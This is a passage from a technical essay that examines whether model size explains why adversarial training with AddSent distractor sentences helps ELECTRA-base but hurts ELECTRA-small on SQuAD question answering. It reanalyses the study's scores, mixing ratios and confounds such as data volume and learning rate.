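# Model size and adversarial training: small and base-scale transformers on adversarial question answering

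## Question answering, distractor sentences and the two encoders

In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. Models built on transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models, match or exceed people on the standard tests. But they often take their answer from a distractor sentence, which is a sentence added to the passage that resembles the question but does not answer it. This weakness is well documented, and a common remedy is adversarial training, which here means training on a mixture of ordinary passages and passages with distractors.

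Adversarial training seems to help some models more than others. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) applied it to two versions of one model. The version with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) improved on passages both with and without distractors. The version with 14 million got better at resisting distractors but worse on ordinary passages. The researchers attribute the difference to size. Whether size is the cause matters in practice, because a developer who accepts that explanation will pay for a larger model, while one who doubts it will first try to change the training.

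### From passage and question to a marked answer

Much of the research uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, sampled 536 articles from 10,000 prominent pages of English Wikipedia and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. They asked workers to use their own words and blocked copying from the paragraph. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs on 23,215 paragraphs. Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, report that version 1.1 has 87,599 pairs for training, 10,570 for development and a hidden test set. Many studies therefore report scores on the development set, and the best-known adversarial test sets consist of altered development passages.

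The model is usually an encoder, a transformer that turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, taking account of the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced an influential encoder and showed how to make it mark answers. The question and the passage go in together as one sequence, and for each token i the encoder produces a vector Tᵢ. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained encoder to a particular task, adds only two new vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The dot product S·Tᵢ is the token's start score, and E·Tᵢ is its end score. A softmax over the passage turns the start scores into probabilities:

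P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

The same formula with E in place of S gives the end probabilities. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the two sets of scores as the outputs of two small layers that share no parameters. To answer a question, the model returns the span from i to j, with j no earlier than i, that has the largest S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ.

During training the correct start s and the correct end e come with the data, and the loss is the sum of two cross-entropies:

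L = −log P(start = s) − log P(end = e)

If the model gives the correct start a probability of 0.8 and the correct end 0.9, the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. If both probabilities drop to 0.1, the loss rises to 4.6. Training adjusts S, E and all the encoder's weights to reduce the loss.

A distractor sentence adds candidate spans that compete with the correct one, and its tokens add terms to the softmax denominator. It also shifts the vectors of the original tokens somewhat, because the encoder processes all the tokens together. The model answers incorrectly if any span in the added sentence outscores the correct span, however high the correct span scores. Adversarial training needs no special loss, because the correct answer stays the same and the usual loss on an altered passage falls when the distractor's scores drop relative to those of the correct tokens.

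### Exact match and F1

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are out of the way. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. For an example, take a disagreement between human answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues mention: "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Let the shorter answer be the prediction and the longer one the reference. EM is 0, because the two differ. For F1 the article drops out, which leaves two words in the prediction and four in the reference, with two in common. Precision, the share of predicted words that appear in the reference, is 2/2. Recall, the share of reference words that appear in the prediction, is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

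F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Where a question has several reference answers, as questions in the development set do, only the best match counts.

EM and F1 scores can differ widely. In the SQuAD 1.1 results that Devlin and colleagues list, people score 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1, and much of that difference comes from disagreements over inessential words like "movement of". The original 2017 distractor experiments report F1, while Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report EM, so their scores cannot be compared directly.

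According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 was 67.75 in August 2016 and passed the human level of 91.22 in September 2018. These scores measure clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered passages, and they turned out to be a poor guide to how well models handle distractor sentences.

### How AddSent makes a distractor sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that a model could do well on SQuAD by finding a phrase of the right type, such as a date or a city, close to words from the question. Such a model should fail when a passage contains two phrases that fit this description. To test this, they defined an adversary as a function that takes a passage, a question and an answer and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy is the model's average score on the altered examples.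 It is meaningful only if a person would still judge the original answer correct and the altered example stays close to the original.

Earlier work on images added noise too faint to see, which made vulnerable models change their answers although nothing relevant in the picture had changed. This approach does not carry over well to text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jia and Liang used this property in AddSent, a program that produces sentences with nearly the same words as the question but a different meaning. They call a model's failure to notice the difference "overstability".

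One of their examples uses a passage about Nikola Tesla. In January 1880, it reports, two of his uncles raised enough money for him to leave Gospić for Prague, where he was to study. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the correct answer is Prague. Slides from a talk by Jia and Liang trace the example through the four steps:

1. Alter the question. The program swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and swaps names and numbers for close neighbors in a table of word vectors. "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and 1880 becomes 1881. If the program finds nothing to change, it gives up and returns the original passage.
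2. Invent an answer of the same type. The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types and looks up a fake answer assigned to that type by hand. Prague becomes Chicago.
3. Turn both into a statement. About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question with the fake answer. The output is often clumsy, as in "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer. One corrected version reads "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

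The distractor sentence goes at the end of the passage because at the beginning it would sit where readers expect a topic sentence, and in the middle it might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. The question is not about Tadakatsu, so Prague remains the only right answer. However, the distractor always comes last and the fake answers come from a short list, so a model in adversarial training could learn to exploit both patterns without reading the passage any more closely.

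Jia and Liang checked 100 passages that had misled one of their models and found only one in which the corrected distractor sentence could pass for an answer to the question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The distractor changed the name of a person, place or other entity in 75 of the 100 passages, used an antonym in 33, and changed a number or date in 17. Some distractors did more than one of these.

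### The worst of several sentences, or one at random

Because five people edit each sentence, a question can have up to five usable distractors. AddSent runs the model on each one and counts the worst result. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random without querying the model.

AddSent is the harder test, partly because it gives a reader several chances to make a careless slip unrelated to the distractor. If a reader has a 5% chance of a slip on any version of a passage, and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one over five versions is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. People make such slips, whereas a trained model normally gives the same answer to the same input every time. Human F1 in the 2017 experiments was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang consider the AddOneSent result more meaningful, which puts the human loss at 3.4 points.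 The pattern of errors supports their view. When people went from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the wrong answer from the distractor in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the models.

The models did far worse than people. Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 on the original passages to 36.4 on AddSent. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison with people, and on it the sixteen systems average about 47, a loss of nearly 29 points. The test sets are still used, but all sixteen systems predate BERT, so these scores do not describe current models.

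Some details of those results suggest what adversarial training needs to teach a model. Distractors fooled models less often when the question repeated a phrase from the passage word for word. For one of the stronger systems, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared a sequence of four words with the passage, against 21.0% of those it got wrong. The system also did better on short questions. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, which may be enough to make the distractor look irrelevant when the question is short, but in a long question most of the words still match. Both patterns are to be expected from a model that counts matching words and gives too little weight to the one that differs.

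Researchers today may well get these test sets from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, and the format of the files can mislead. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 3,560 rows for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, although the 2017 experiments used a sample of 1,000 questions. Each row holds one version of a passage, and its identifier shows whether that version is altered or original. The worst-case rule is not in the file, so users have to apply it themselves by grouping the rows for each question and keeping the lowest score. If a model answers a question correctly on the original passage and on two of three altered versions, a plain average over the four rows gives 75%, but AddSent's rule gives 0. Studies that average over rows will therefore tend to report higher adversarial accuracy than the 2017 procedure would for the same model.

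### ELECTRA-small and ELECTRA-base

The two models in the 2026 comparison are from the ELECTRA family of encoders, which Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced as an alternative to BERT that takes less compute to train.

| | ELECTRA-small | ELECTRA-base |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 |
| Hidden width | 256 | 768 |
| Attention heads | 4 | 12 |
| Inner width of feed-forward layers | 1,024 | 3,072 |
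| Width of token embeddings | 128 | 768 |
| Parameters | 14 million | 110 million |

Hidden width is the number of components in each token's vector, and an attention head is a unit through which a token draws information from other tokens. ELECTRA-small computes the start score from 256 numbers per token and ELECTRA-base from 768. Both encoders have 12 layers, so comparing them contrasts a narrower encoder with a wider one and can't show the effect of depth.

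A transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward part. Twelve layers have 9.4 million weights at width 256 and 84.9 million at width 768. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens adds 3.8 million and 23 million respectively, for totals of roughly 13 and 108 million, close to the published figures. Tripling the width multiplies the size of the layers by nine. It also makes the model slower. Clark and colleagues estimate that ELECTRA-base needs about eight times as many operations as ELECTRA-small to process the same short text.

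Both encoders are pretrained on ordinary text before fine-tuning. BERT's pretraining hides about 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts what they were. In ELECTRA's pretraining, a small auxiliary network called the generator proposes plausible substitutes for some tokens, and the main network labels every token as original or replaced. If the generator proposes the original word, the correct label is "original". *More Efficient NLP Model Pre-training with ELECTRA* (Clark and Luong, 2020) gives the example of a sentence in which "ate" replaces "cooked", a plausible substitute that fits the context less well. After pretraining, the developers discard the generator and keep the main network as the encoder for fine-tuning. ELECTRA has the advantage of learning from every token in the text, while BERT learns only from the hidden ones.

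ELECTRA does comparatively well on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes unanswerable questions, and Clark and colleagues suggest that practice at spotting plausible fakes may help there. The case for it helping against distractors looks weaker. After crowdworkers have corrected it, the sentence about Tadakatsu is normal English and no word in it looks out of place. It is wrong only as an answer to a question about Tesla, and replacement detection does not train a model to compare a sentence with a question.

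Two further details of ELECTRA are relevant to robustness. First, for SQuAD, Clark and colleagues used an output stage that chooses the start and end of the answer jointly, whereas BERT's scores them separately. Separate choices can produce very bad answers when there is a distractor. BiDAF, one of the systems from 2017, sometimes gave an answer of more than 29 words, which can happen when the predicted end of the span falls in the distractor but the start does not. Second, ELECTRA-small and ELECTRA-base differ in their pretraining, including its compute, and in the learning rates that suit them, as well as in width.

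### Two procedures under one name

In research on distractors, adversarial training usually means training on a mixture of clean and altered passages. Researchers prepare the altered passages in advance and train the model on both kinds with the loss given above. A mixing ratio of 80-20 means 80% clean and 20% adversarial examples. Jia and Liang tried this in 2017 with uncorrected distractors, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh do the same with other proportions and a pretrained encoder. The aim is to raise adversarial accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. When adversarial accuracy rises but clean accuracy falls as a result, researchers call this a robustness-accuracy trade-off.

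Gradient-based adversarial training comes from work on images and involves no prepared examples. At each step the procedure calculates how the loss would respond to small changes in the input, moves the input a short distance in the direction that makes the loss worse, and trains the model on the result. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimize the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

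where x is the input, y the correct answer and ε the largest change allowed. Words do not come in small increments, so for text the change δ applies to the word vectors. The passage keeps all its words and gains no new sentence.

In gradient-based adversarial training, the attack adapts to the model as it learns, whereas prepared distractors stay the same throughout, so a model can pick up their peculiarities. There is little reason to assume that the two procedures need equally large models, so a finding that gradient-based training needs a large network does not show that training on a mixture with prepared distractors needs one too.

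### What "capacity" can mean

Explanations that attribute a trade-off to model size tend to rely on the word "capacity", which has several meanings. One is storage, the number of separate facts or labels a network can hold in its weights. A model without enough storage cannot fit its own training data, so its training loss stays high however long it trains.

Capacity can also refer to the functions a network can express. In this sense, ELECTRA-small lacks capacity if no setting of its 14 million parameters would let it answer questions well on both clean and altered passages. Better training could not overcome this limit, because it would come from the architecture. This is a strong claim, and a single set of weights that did well on both kinds of passage would refute it.

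The weakest sense concerns what training can reach from the starting weights, with a given set of examples, learning rate and number of steps. Training may never find a good setting of the weights, even if one exists. Size may well matter here, since wide networks are often easier to train, but so may every other part of the training recipe. A high training loss does not show whether the network has too little storage or training failed to find good weights, because a poorly chosen learning rate can cause a high loss even in a network with enough storage.

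A network can express any solution it reaches in training, so one good run with a small encoder proves that the architecture is sufficient, but a bad run proves only that one training recipe failed. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh move between what a network can express and what training reaches. They credit ELECTRA-base with "sufficient representational capacity to encode both" AddSent's patterns and a more varied set of attacks, which is a claim about what the network can express or store. They write that ELECTRA-small had "insufficient parameters to learn both", which could equally be a claim about what training reached. An experiment to separate these possibilities has to keep the small encoder and vary how it learns.

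## ELECTRA-small against ELECTRA-base on AddSent

In a paper that grew out of a course at the University of Texas at Austin, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh first ask how easily AddSent misleads ELECTRA-small, what the model's mistakes have in common, and whether training aimed at those mistakes can help without lowering clean accuracy. They turned to model size only after ELECTRA-small responded badly to adversarial training. They attributed this to a lack of capacity and trained ELECTRA-base to test that explanation.

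### Before adversarial training

ELECTRA-small and ELECTRA-base were both fine-tuned only on ordinary SQuAD passages, without distractors. ELECTRA-small had an EM of 78.16 on SQuAD and 53.99 on AddSent, while ELECTRA-base had 85.46 and 68.90. The drop from SQuAD to AddSent was 24.17 points for ELECTRA-small and 16.56 for ELECTRA-base.

ELECTRA-base's clean score is close to the 84.5 that Clark and colleagues report for it on the same test, the median of ten fine-tuning runs. They also found that ELECTRA-base did better than ELECTRA-small on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with an average of 85.1 against 79.9.

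The AddSent scores are probably plain averages over rows. One of the researchers' breakdowns covers all 3,560 rows of the file that Hugging Face distributes, and they do not mention keeping only the worst result for each question. Averaging would raise both encoders' scores, but the two remain comparable.

### The small encoder's mistakes

The researchers sorted 2,089 errors that ELECTRA-small made on AddSent. (The counts do not quite match the EM of 53.99, because 2,089 errors in 3,560 rows would give an EM of 41.3.) Questions asking why or how were among the hardest. The model answered 41.5% of them correctly, compared with 54% to 57% of questions about people, places and numbers. Sports scores such as "24-10" had the lowest accuracy of any answer type, 12.5%, though there were only 24 of them.

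The researchers found it most useful to classify errors by linguistic pattern. They linked 40.4% of the errors to negation and 29.9% to entity substitution, in which the model gives the right type of answer, such as a name, date or place, but picks the wrong one. An error can count under more than one pattern.

Entity substitution is expected, since most AddSent distractors swap one name for another. Negation is harder to explain, because the AddSent program substitutes antonyms and similar names but has no step that inserts "not". The researchers' example, a passage in which some sources expected the Panthers to win the Super Bowl "but did not", does not match how AddSent builds sentences. They may have counted any passage containing a negation word. They also do not report how often negation occurs in the passages that the encoder handled correctly, so the 40.4% does not show that negation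 causes errors.

Many of the mistakes may have nothing to do with distractors. ELECTRA-small gets 21.84% of ordinary SQuAD questions wrong by exact match, nearly half its 46.01% error rate on AddSent. The researchers classed 30.6% of the errors as partial matches, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", and only 20.7% as answers coming from a distractor. Jia and Liang found a much higher share in 2017, but they counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the distractor was added, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

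### Five mixing ratios

The researchers then fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on each of five mixtures of SQuAD and AddSent examples for three epochs (passes through the training data). The changes in this table are relative to training on SQuAD alone.

| Training data | AddSent EM | Change | SQuAD EM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 53.99 | | 78.16 | |
| 90-10 | 64.78 | +10.79 | 63.54 | −14.62 |
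| 80-20 | 66.57 | +12.58 | 62.85 | −15.31 |
| 70-30 | 50.90 | −3.09 | 50.19 | −27.97 |
| 60-40 | 47.02 | −6.97 | 48.82 | −29.34 |
| 50-50 | 45.62 | −8.37 | 44.87 | −33.29 |

They call 80-20 the optimal ratio because it gives the highest AddSent score. Whether a developer should want it is another matter, since the encoder loses more on clean passages than it gains on AddSent. Suppose a share p of the passages in some application resemble AddSent and the rest resemble SQuAD. The 80-20 encoder gives more correct answers than the original one only if

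12.58 × p > 15.31 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 55%. Few applications will meet that many distractors. The 80-20 encoder also does better on AddSent than on SQuAD, which is the reverse of the usual order.

Nearly all of the drop in clean score at 80-20 is already present at 90-10; raising the adversarial share from 10% to 20% lowers the score by only another 0.69 points. Going from 20% to 30%, however, lowers the clean score by 12.66 points and the AddSent score by 15.67. At adversarial shares of 30% and above, the encoder does worse on both tests than it did before adversarial training, so only the 90-10 and 80-20 results show a trade-off.

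Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh call the fall beyond 20% "catastrophic overfitting". In their view, ELECTRA-small lacks the capacity to learn from so many adversarial examples, so it fits their patterns and does worse on everything else. But an encoder that had overfitted to AddSent should still do well on AddSent, and ELECTRA-small does not.

A large share of adversarial training data does not necessarily ruin a model, either. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, a system that predates BERT, on the whole SQuAD training set plus one altered copy of each example, so about half the data was adversarial but BiDAF still saw every clean example. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its F1 on the original passages fell only from 75.8 to 75.1. ELECTRA-small may also be able to score higher than 66.57 with adversarial training, since Chang's *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports 72.5 EM on adversarial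 SQuAD passages with the same encoder.

### Four further kinds of distractor

The collapse at the higher ratios made the researchers suspect that ELECTRA-small was learning quirks of AddSent, and they tried to prevent this with more varied examples. To their 1,779 AddSent training examples they added 715 new ones, each with a further misleading sentence. They illustrate the four kinds with a passage according to which the Eiffel Tower was built in 1889, followed by a distractor that mentions 1887:

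- Paraphrase attacks (217 examples) offer a wrong answer in hedged language. Some people might argue for 1887, the added sentence runs, though this is debated.
- Entity swaps (211) put forward a wrong name from the passage, here Gustave Eiffel.
- Negation attacks (221) mention a wrong answer in order to deny it: "Contrary to popular belief, 1887 is not the correct answer."
- Numeric attacks (66) cite a misleading number or date as an alternative.

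AddSent's distractors repeat most of the question, but these sentences repeat almost none of it, at least in the illustrations. Training a model to ignore them may therefore do little to improve its score on AddSent.

The results for ELECTRA-small were mixed. This table gives the effect of the new examples at each ratio.

| Mixing ratio | Effect on AddSent EM | Effect on SQuAD EM |
|---|---|---|
| 90-10 | −1.35 | +1.39 |
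| 80-20 | −3.09 | +3.75 |
| 70-30 | +1.07 | +3.75 |
| 60-40 | +2.47 | +4.96 |
| 50-50 | +6.51 | +7.33 |

(For 60-40 the researchers give two different clean scores without the new examples, 48.82 and 46.75. The table uses 46.75, which they list beside these results. With 48.82, the effect would be +2.89.)

The new examples helped ELECTRA-small most at the ratios where it had done worst, but its scores there remained low. At 50-50 it reached 52.13 on AddSent and 52.20 on SQuAD, both below its scores before any adversarial training. At 80-20 its AddSent score fell from 66.57 to 63.48. The researchers conclude from this decline that ELECTRA-small has too few parameters to learn AddSent's patterns and the new ones at the same time.

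The clean scores do not fit this explanation very well. If the encoder had no spare capacity, one would expect four more kinds of distractor to displace more of what it had learned about ordinary passages, but clean accuracy rose at all five ratios.

### ELECTRA-base at 80-20

If ELECTRA-small had too few parameters to learn both kinds of passage, an encoder with eight times as many should be able to. The researchers trained ELECTRA-base at 80-20, again for three epochs, which took less than 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. The training data, including the four new kinds of attack, contained 10,570 SQuAD examples and 2,495 adversarial ones.

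| Encoder and training data | AddSent EM | SQuAD EM |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SQuAD only | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| ELECTRA-small, 80-20 | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| ELECTRA-small, 80-20 with new attacks | 63.48 | 66.60 |
| ELECTRA-base, SQuAD only | 68.90 | 85.46 |
| ELECTRA-base, 80-20 | 88.43 | 89.97 |
| ELECTRA-base, 80-20 with new attacks | 86.12 | 87.92 |

With the ordinary 80-20 mixture, ELECTRA-base gained 19.53 points on AddSent and 4.51 on SQuAD, without the trade-off that ELECTRA-small showed at the same ratio. Its loss from distractors shrank from 16.56 points to 1.54.

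The clean score is surprisingly high for an encoder of this size. It slightly exceeds the 89.7 that Clark and colleagues' best ELECTRA model reached on SQuAD with 335 million parameters, about three times as many. One possible reason is that the training and test data overlap, since 10,570 is also the number of questions in SQuAD's development set.

The new attacks lowered the AddSent score of both encoders at 80-20, by 3.09 points for ELECTRA-small and 2.31 for ELECTRA-base. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute ELECTRA-small's decline to a shortage of parameters, but suggest that for ELECTRA-base the new examples diluted a training signal that was already sufficient. Dilution would explain both declines equally well. ELECTRA-base also had the larger relative increase in AddSent errors, which rose by 20%, from 11.57 to 13.88 per hundred rows, while ELECTRA-small's rose by 9%, from 33.43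 to 36.52. The AddSent decline at 80-20 is therefore poor evidence of a problem peculiar to small models, even though it led the researchers to try a larger one.

The new attacks raised ELECTRA-small's score on clean passages by 3.75 points and lowered ELECTRA-base's by 2.05. The smaller model therefore exchanged some adversarial accuracy for clean accuracy, while the larger one got worse on both.

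### The argument for a capacity bottleneck

ELECTRA-small loses clean accuracy as soon as adversarial examples enter its training data, and it collapses when they make up 30%. More varied examples restore some clean accuracy but lower adversarial accuracy at the best ratio. This suggests to the researchers that the encoder can improve on one kind of passage only by getting worse on the other, as it would if it had too few parameters to handle both well. If so, a larger encoder should avoid this tradeoff, and ELECTRA-base did.

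They take this as confirmation that capacity was "the primary constraint". They also advise developers to prioritize a larger model over more varied data, because the larger encoder beat the small one by 21.86 points on AddSent after the same kind of training, while the new attacks brought no gain there at the best ratio.

A merit of the capacity explanation is that it can be tested. If ELECTRA-base had also lost 15 points on clean passages, that would have been evidence against it. But ELECTRA-base was already the better model, so it would be expected to score higher after adversarial training even if ELECTRA-small had not run out of capacity. The 21.86-point difference includes both this initial advantage and anything adversarial training added to it.

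### Dividing up the gap

The two parts are easy to separate, because the researchers report both encoders before and after training:

gap after = gap before + (gain of ELECTRA-base − gain of ELECTRA-small)

For AddSent this gives

21.86 = 14.91 + (19.53 − 12.58) = 14.91 + 6.95

and for SQuAD, where the small encoder's gain is negative,

27.12 = 7.30 + (4.51 + 15.31) = 7.30 + 19.82

About two thirds of ELECTRA-base's lead over ELECTRA-small on AddSent existed before either model had trained on distractors. Adversarial training raised both scores substantially, but it raised ELECTRA-base's by 6.95 points more. On clean passages, by contrast, only 7.30 points of the 27.12-point lead existed before adversarial training.

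The 6.95 points may understate the difference in how well the two encoders learned to resist distractors, because ELECTRA-base started from a higher score, where gains are harder to make. Adversarial training removed 63% of ELECTRA-base's errors on AddSent and 27% of ELECTRA-small's. The smaller reduction still indicates that ELECTRA-small learned a good deal about distractors.

ELECTRA-small lost accuracy on ordinary passages after adversarial training. The gap between the two models on these passages widened by 19.82 points, of which 15.31 came from ELECTRA-small getting worse and 4.51 from ELECTRA-base getting better. If ELECTRA-small had stayed at 78.16, there would be no trade-off to explain. Most of the case for a capacity bottleneck therefore rests on this one loss, and the case would be considerably weaker if something else, such as an unsuitable learning rate, could have caused it.

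With the four new attacks in the training data, the AddSent gap widens by a similar amount, 7.73 points, but the clean gap widens by 14.02 points instead of 19.82. So some of the small encoder's clean loss depends on which adversarial examples go into the mixture, even when its size and nominal ratio stay the same.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also compare the benefit of a larger model with that of adversarial training. The AddSent score rises by 34.44 points, from 53.99 for ELECTRA-small without adversarial training to 88.43 for ELECTRA-base with it. They train the small model adversarially first, which adds 12.58 points, and then replace it with the larger one, which adds 21.86. On this basis they call the change of model the biggest improvement. But the result depends on the order of the steps. Switching to the larger model first adds 14.91 points, and adversarial training then adds 19.53,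 so the training contributes more. Averaged over the two orders, the larger model adds about 18 points and adversarial training about 16.

On these figures, ELECTRA-base is the easy choice for a developer who can run either encoder, because it scores higher on both tests with every kind of training that the researchers tried on both models. How the gap divides matters more to someone who has to use the small encoder, perhaps because the model must run on a phone, and who needs to know whether its lower score on the clean test is unavoidable.

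### Losses aimed at negation and names

Finally, the researchers designed a training method for each of the two most common patterns in their error analysis. Both methods start from the 80-20 mixture.

The method for negation adds two kinds of example. In one, a negated sentence joins the passage and the answer stays the same: the Broncos won, some claim they didn't, and the answer is still the Broncos. In the other, the negation goes into the statement that contained the answer, so that the Broncos did not win and the question no longer has an answer. Every example with a negation word then counts three times as much in the loss:

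L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (ℓᵢ,start + ℓᵢ,end), with wᵢ = 3 for negation and 1 otherwise

Here N is the number of examples, and the two terms in brackets are the usual cross-entropies for the start and end of the answer. The gain over plain 80-20 training was small, at 0.50 points on AddSent (to 88.93) and 0.10 on SQuAD (to 90.07).

The method for entities is more elaborate. A program that recognizes names, dates, places and similar items goes through each passage and picks out up to five that have the same type as the correct answer. These serve as "hard negatives", wrong answers that a model could easily mistake for the right one. Let z₊ be the score of the correct span, meaning its start score plus its end score, and let z₁, z₂ and so on be the scores of the hard negatives. The method adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for ranking the correct span above them:

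L_contrast = −log [exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))]

L_total = 0.5 × L_QA + 0.5 × L_contrast

where L_QA is the usual question-answering loss. In the passage about Tesla's move to Prague, the hard negatives would include Gospić and, from the distractor, Chicago. Suppose the model scores Prague at 8, Chicago at 7 and Gospić at 4. The contrastive loss is then 0.33, nearly all of it due to Chicago. If Chicago's score drops to 5, the loss drops to 0.07. The usual loss also penalizes a high score for Chicago, but it treats starts and ends separately and compares the correct tokens with all the others in the passage. The contrastive loss compares whole answers, and only with their closest rivals.

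This produced the best scores in the study, 89.89 on AddSent and 90.73 on SQuAD, a gap of 0.84 points. The researchers describe this as closing 94.9% of the original 16.56-point gap. Plain 80-20 training had already closed 90.7% of it, so the new loss accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

Entity-aware training improved AddSent scores nearly three times as much as negation-aware training did, although the error analysis had ranked negation first. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest that plain adversarial training had already fixed most negation errors. It is also possible that negation was never a major cause of failure on AddSent, whose distractors mostly change names.

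They applied both methods only to ELECTRA-base, which got just 11.57% of AddSent rows wrong and had lost no accuracy on ordinary passages. ELECTRA-small had much more to gain from a loss function that singles out misleading names, and testing it would have shown whether a different training method could reduce its 15-point drop on ordinary passages.

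## Whether the comparison isolates model size

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh replaced a small encoder with a larger one and attribute the better results to its extra parameters. That conclusion is sound only if nothing else that affects the scores changed. Some other differences are established, either because they are stated in a published document or because they can be calculated from the published scores. Others are only inferred, and some very important details are unknown, including the learning rate for ELECTRA-small.

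### Where the small encoder started

ELECTRA-small scored 78.16 EM on SQuAD at baseline but 62.85 after adversarial training at the 80-20 ratio. Adversarial training reduced the model's existing SQuAD performance only if it started from an encoder already trained on SQuAD. If it started from the pretrained encoder instead, the model may have scored lower because it trained on far fewer ordinary passages than the baseline did.

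The researchers do not say whether ELECTRA-small started from the pretrained encoder or from a model already trained on SQuAD. The pretrained encoder seems more likely, because nine tenths of the 90-10 mixture is ordinary SQuAD, and it is hard to see why a model that already handled such passages well would lose 14.62 points while training on more of them. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) took an ELECTRA-small that scored 78.54 EM on SQuAD and trained it further on 700 passages that all contained distractors, and it lost 3 points. For ELECTRA-base, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh specify that they started from Google's pretrained encoder, which had no SQuAD training.

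If ELECTRA-small also started from pretrained weights, its 80-20 score should be compared with the score of the same encoder trained on the same ordinary passages without the adversarial ones. The researchers report no such run, so readers can't tell how much of the 15.31 points is due to distractors.

Even if the loss is real, model size may not be the cause. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed diagnosing why a trained model fails on a difficult test set by training it further on a few examples from that set and checking whether its scores on the original and difficult tests change. If neither score changes, they infer a weakness in the model. If the original test score falls, they suspect that the new examples contradict the original data, for instance because one of the datasets contains a pattern that gives answers away. ELECTRA-small's result at 80-20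 fits this last case, since its adversarial score rose and its clean score fell.

### How much data each mixture contained

The researchers had 1,779 AddSent examples for training. If they used each one once and filled the rest of each mixture with ordinary passages, a mixture with adversarial share a contains 1,779 / a examples. Raising the share from 10% to 50% then shrinks the training set to a fifth of its size. The table shows the sizes this formula gives for the original mixtures and for those with the four new kinds of attack, which had 2,495 adversarial examples.

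| Mixing ratio | Examples, AddSent only | SQuAD EM | Examples, with new attacks | SQuAD EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-10 | 17,790 | 63.54 | 24,950 | 64.93 |
| 80-20 | 8,895 | 62.85 | 12,475 | 66.60 |
| 70-30 | 5,930 | 50.19 | 8,317 | 53.94 |
| 60-40 | 4,448 | 48.82 | 6,238 | 51.71 |
| 50-50 | 3,558 | 44.87 | 4,990 | 52.20 |

On this assumption, the 50-50 mixture has only 1,779 ordinary passages, about 2% of the SQuAD training set. An encoder of any size that learns question answering from so few passages would do badly on both tests, as ELECTRA-small did.

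The runs with new attacks support this explanation. They have about 40% more data at the same ratio, and all five have higher clean scores, with the largest gain where data was scarcest. The capacity explanation does not easily account for this result. Across all ten runs, the ranking by clean score nearly matches the ranking by amount of data (the rank correlation is 0.93).

The amount of data does not fully explain the loss of clean accuracy. Going from 90-10 to 80-20 halves the mixture, and clean accuracy falls by 0.69 points. Going from 80-20 to 70-30 shrinks it by only a third, but accuracy falls by 12.66 points. The gradual reduction in data does not account for such a sudden drop, although the drop could be partly chance because there was only one run per ratio.

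The mixture sizes in the table are also inferred. The researchers give separate counts of SQuAD and adversarial examples for only one mixture, the 80-20 mixture with the new attacks. It has 13,065 examples, 19.1% of them adversarial, which is reasonably close to the table. But elsewhere they give 10,570, their count of SQuAD examples, as the size of the whole 80-20 mixture. For the other ratios, they may have repeated adversarial examples to reach the intended share.

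### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Clark and colleagues chose a fine-tuning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for ELECTRA-small and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for ELECTRA-base, after finding that small models benefit from a larger rate.

The width of the encoders suggests why. AdamW, the optimizer that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh used for ELECTRA-base, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step. In an encoder of width d, if every component of the start vector S moves in the helpful direction, a token's start score S·T changes by about

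η × d × (average size of a component of T)

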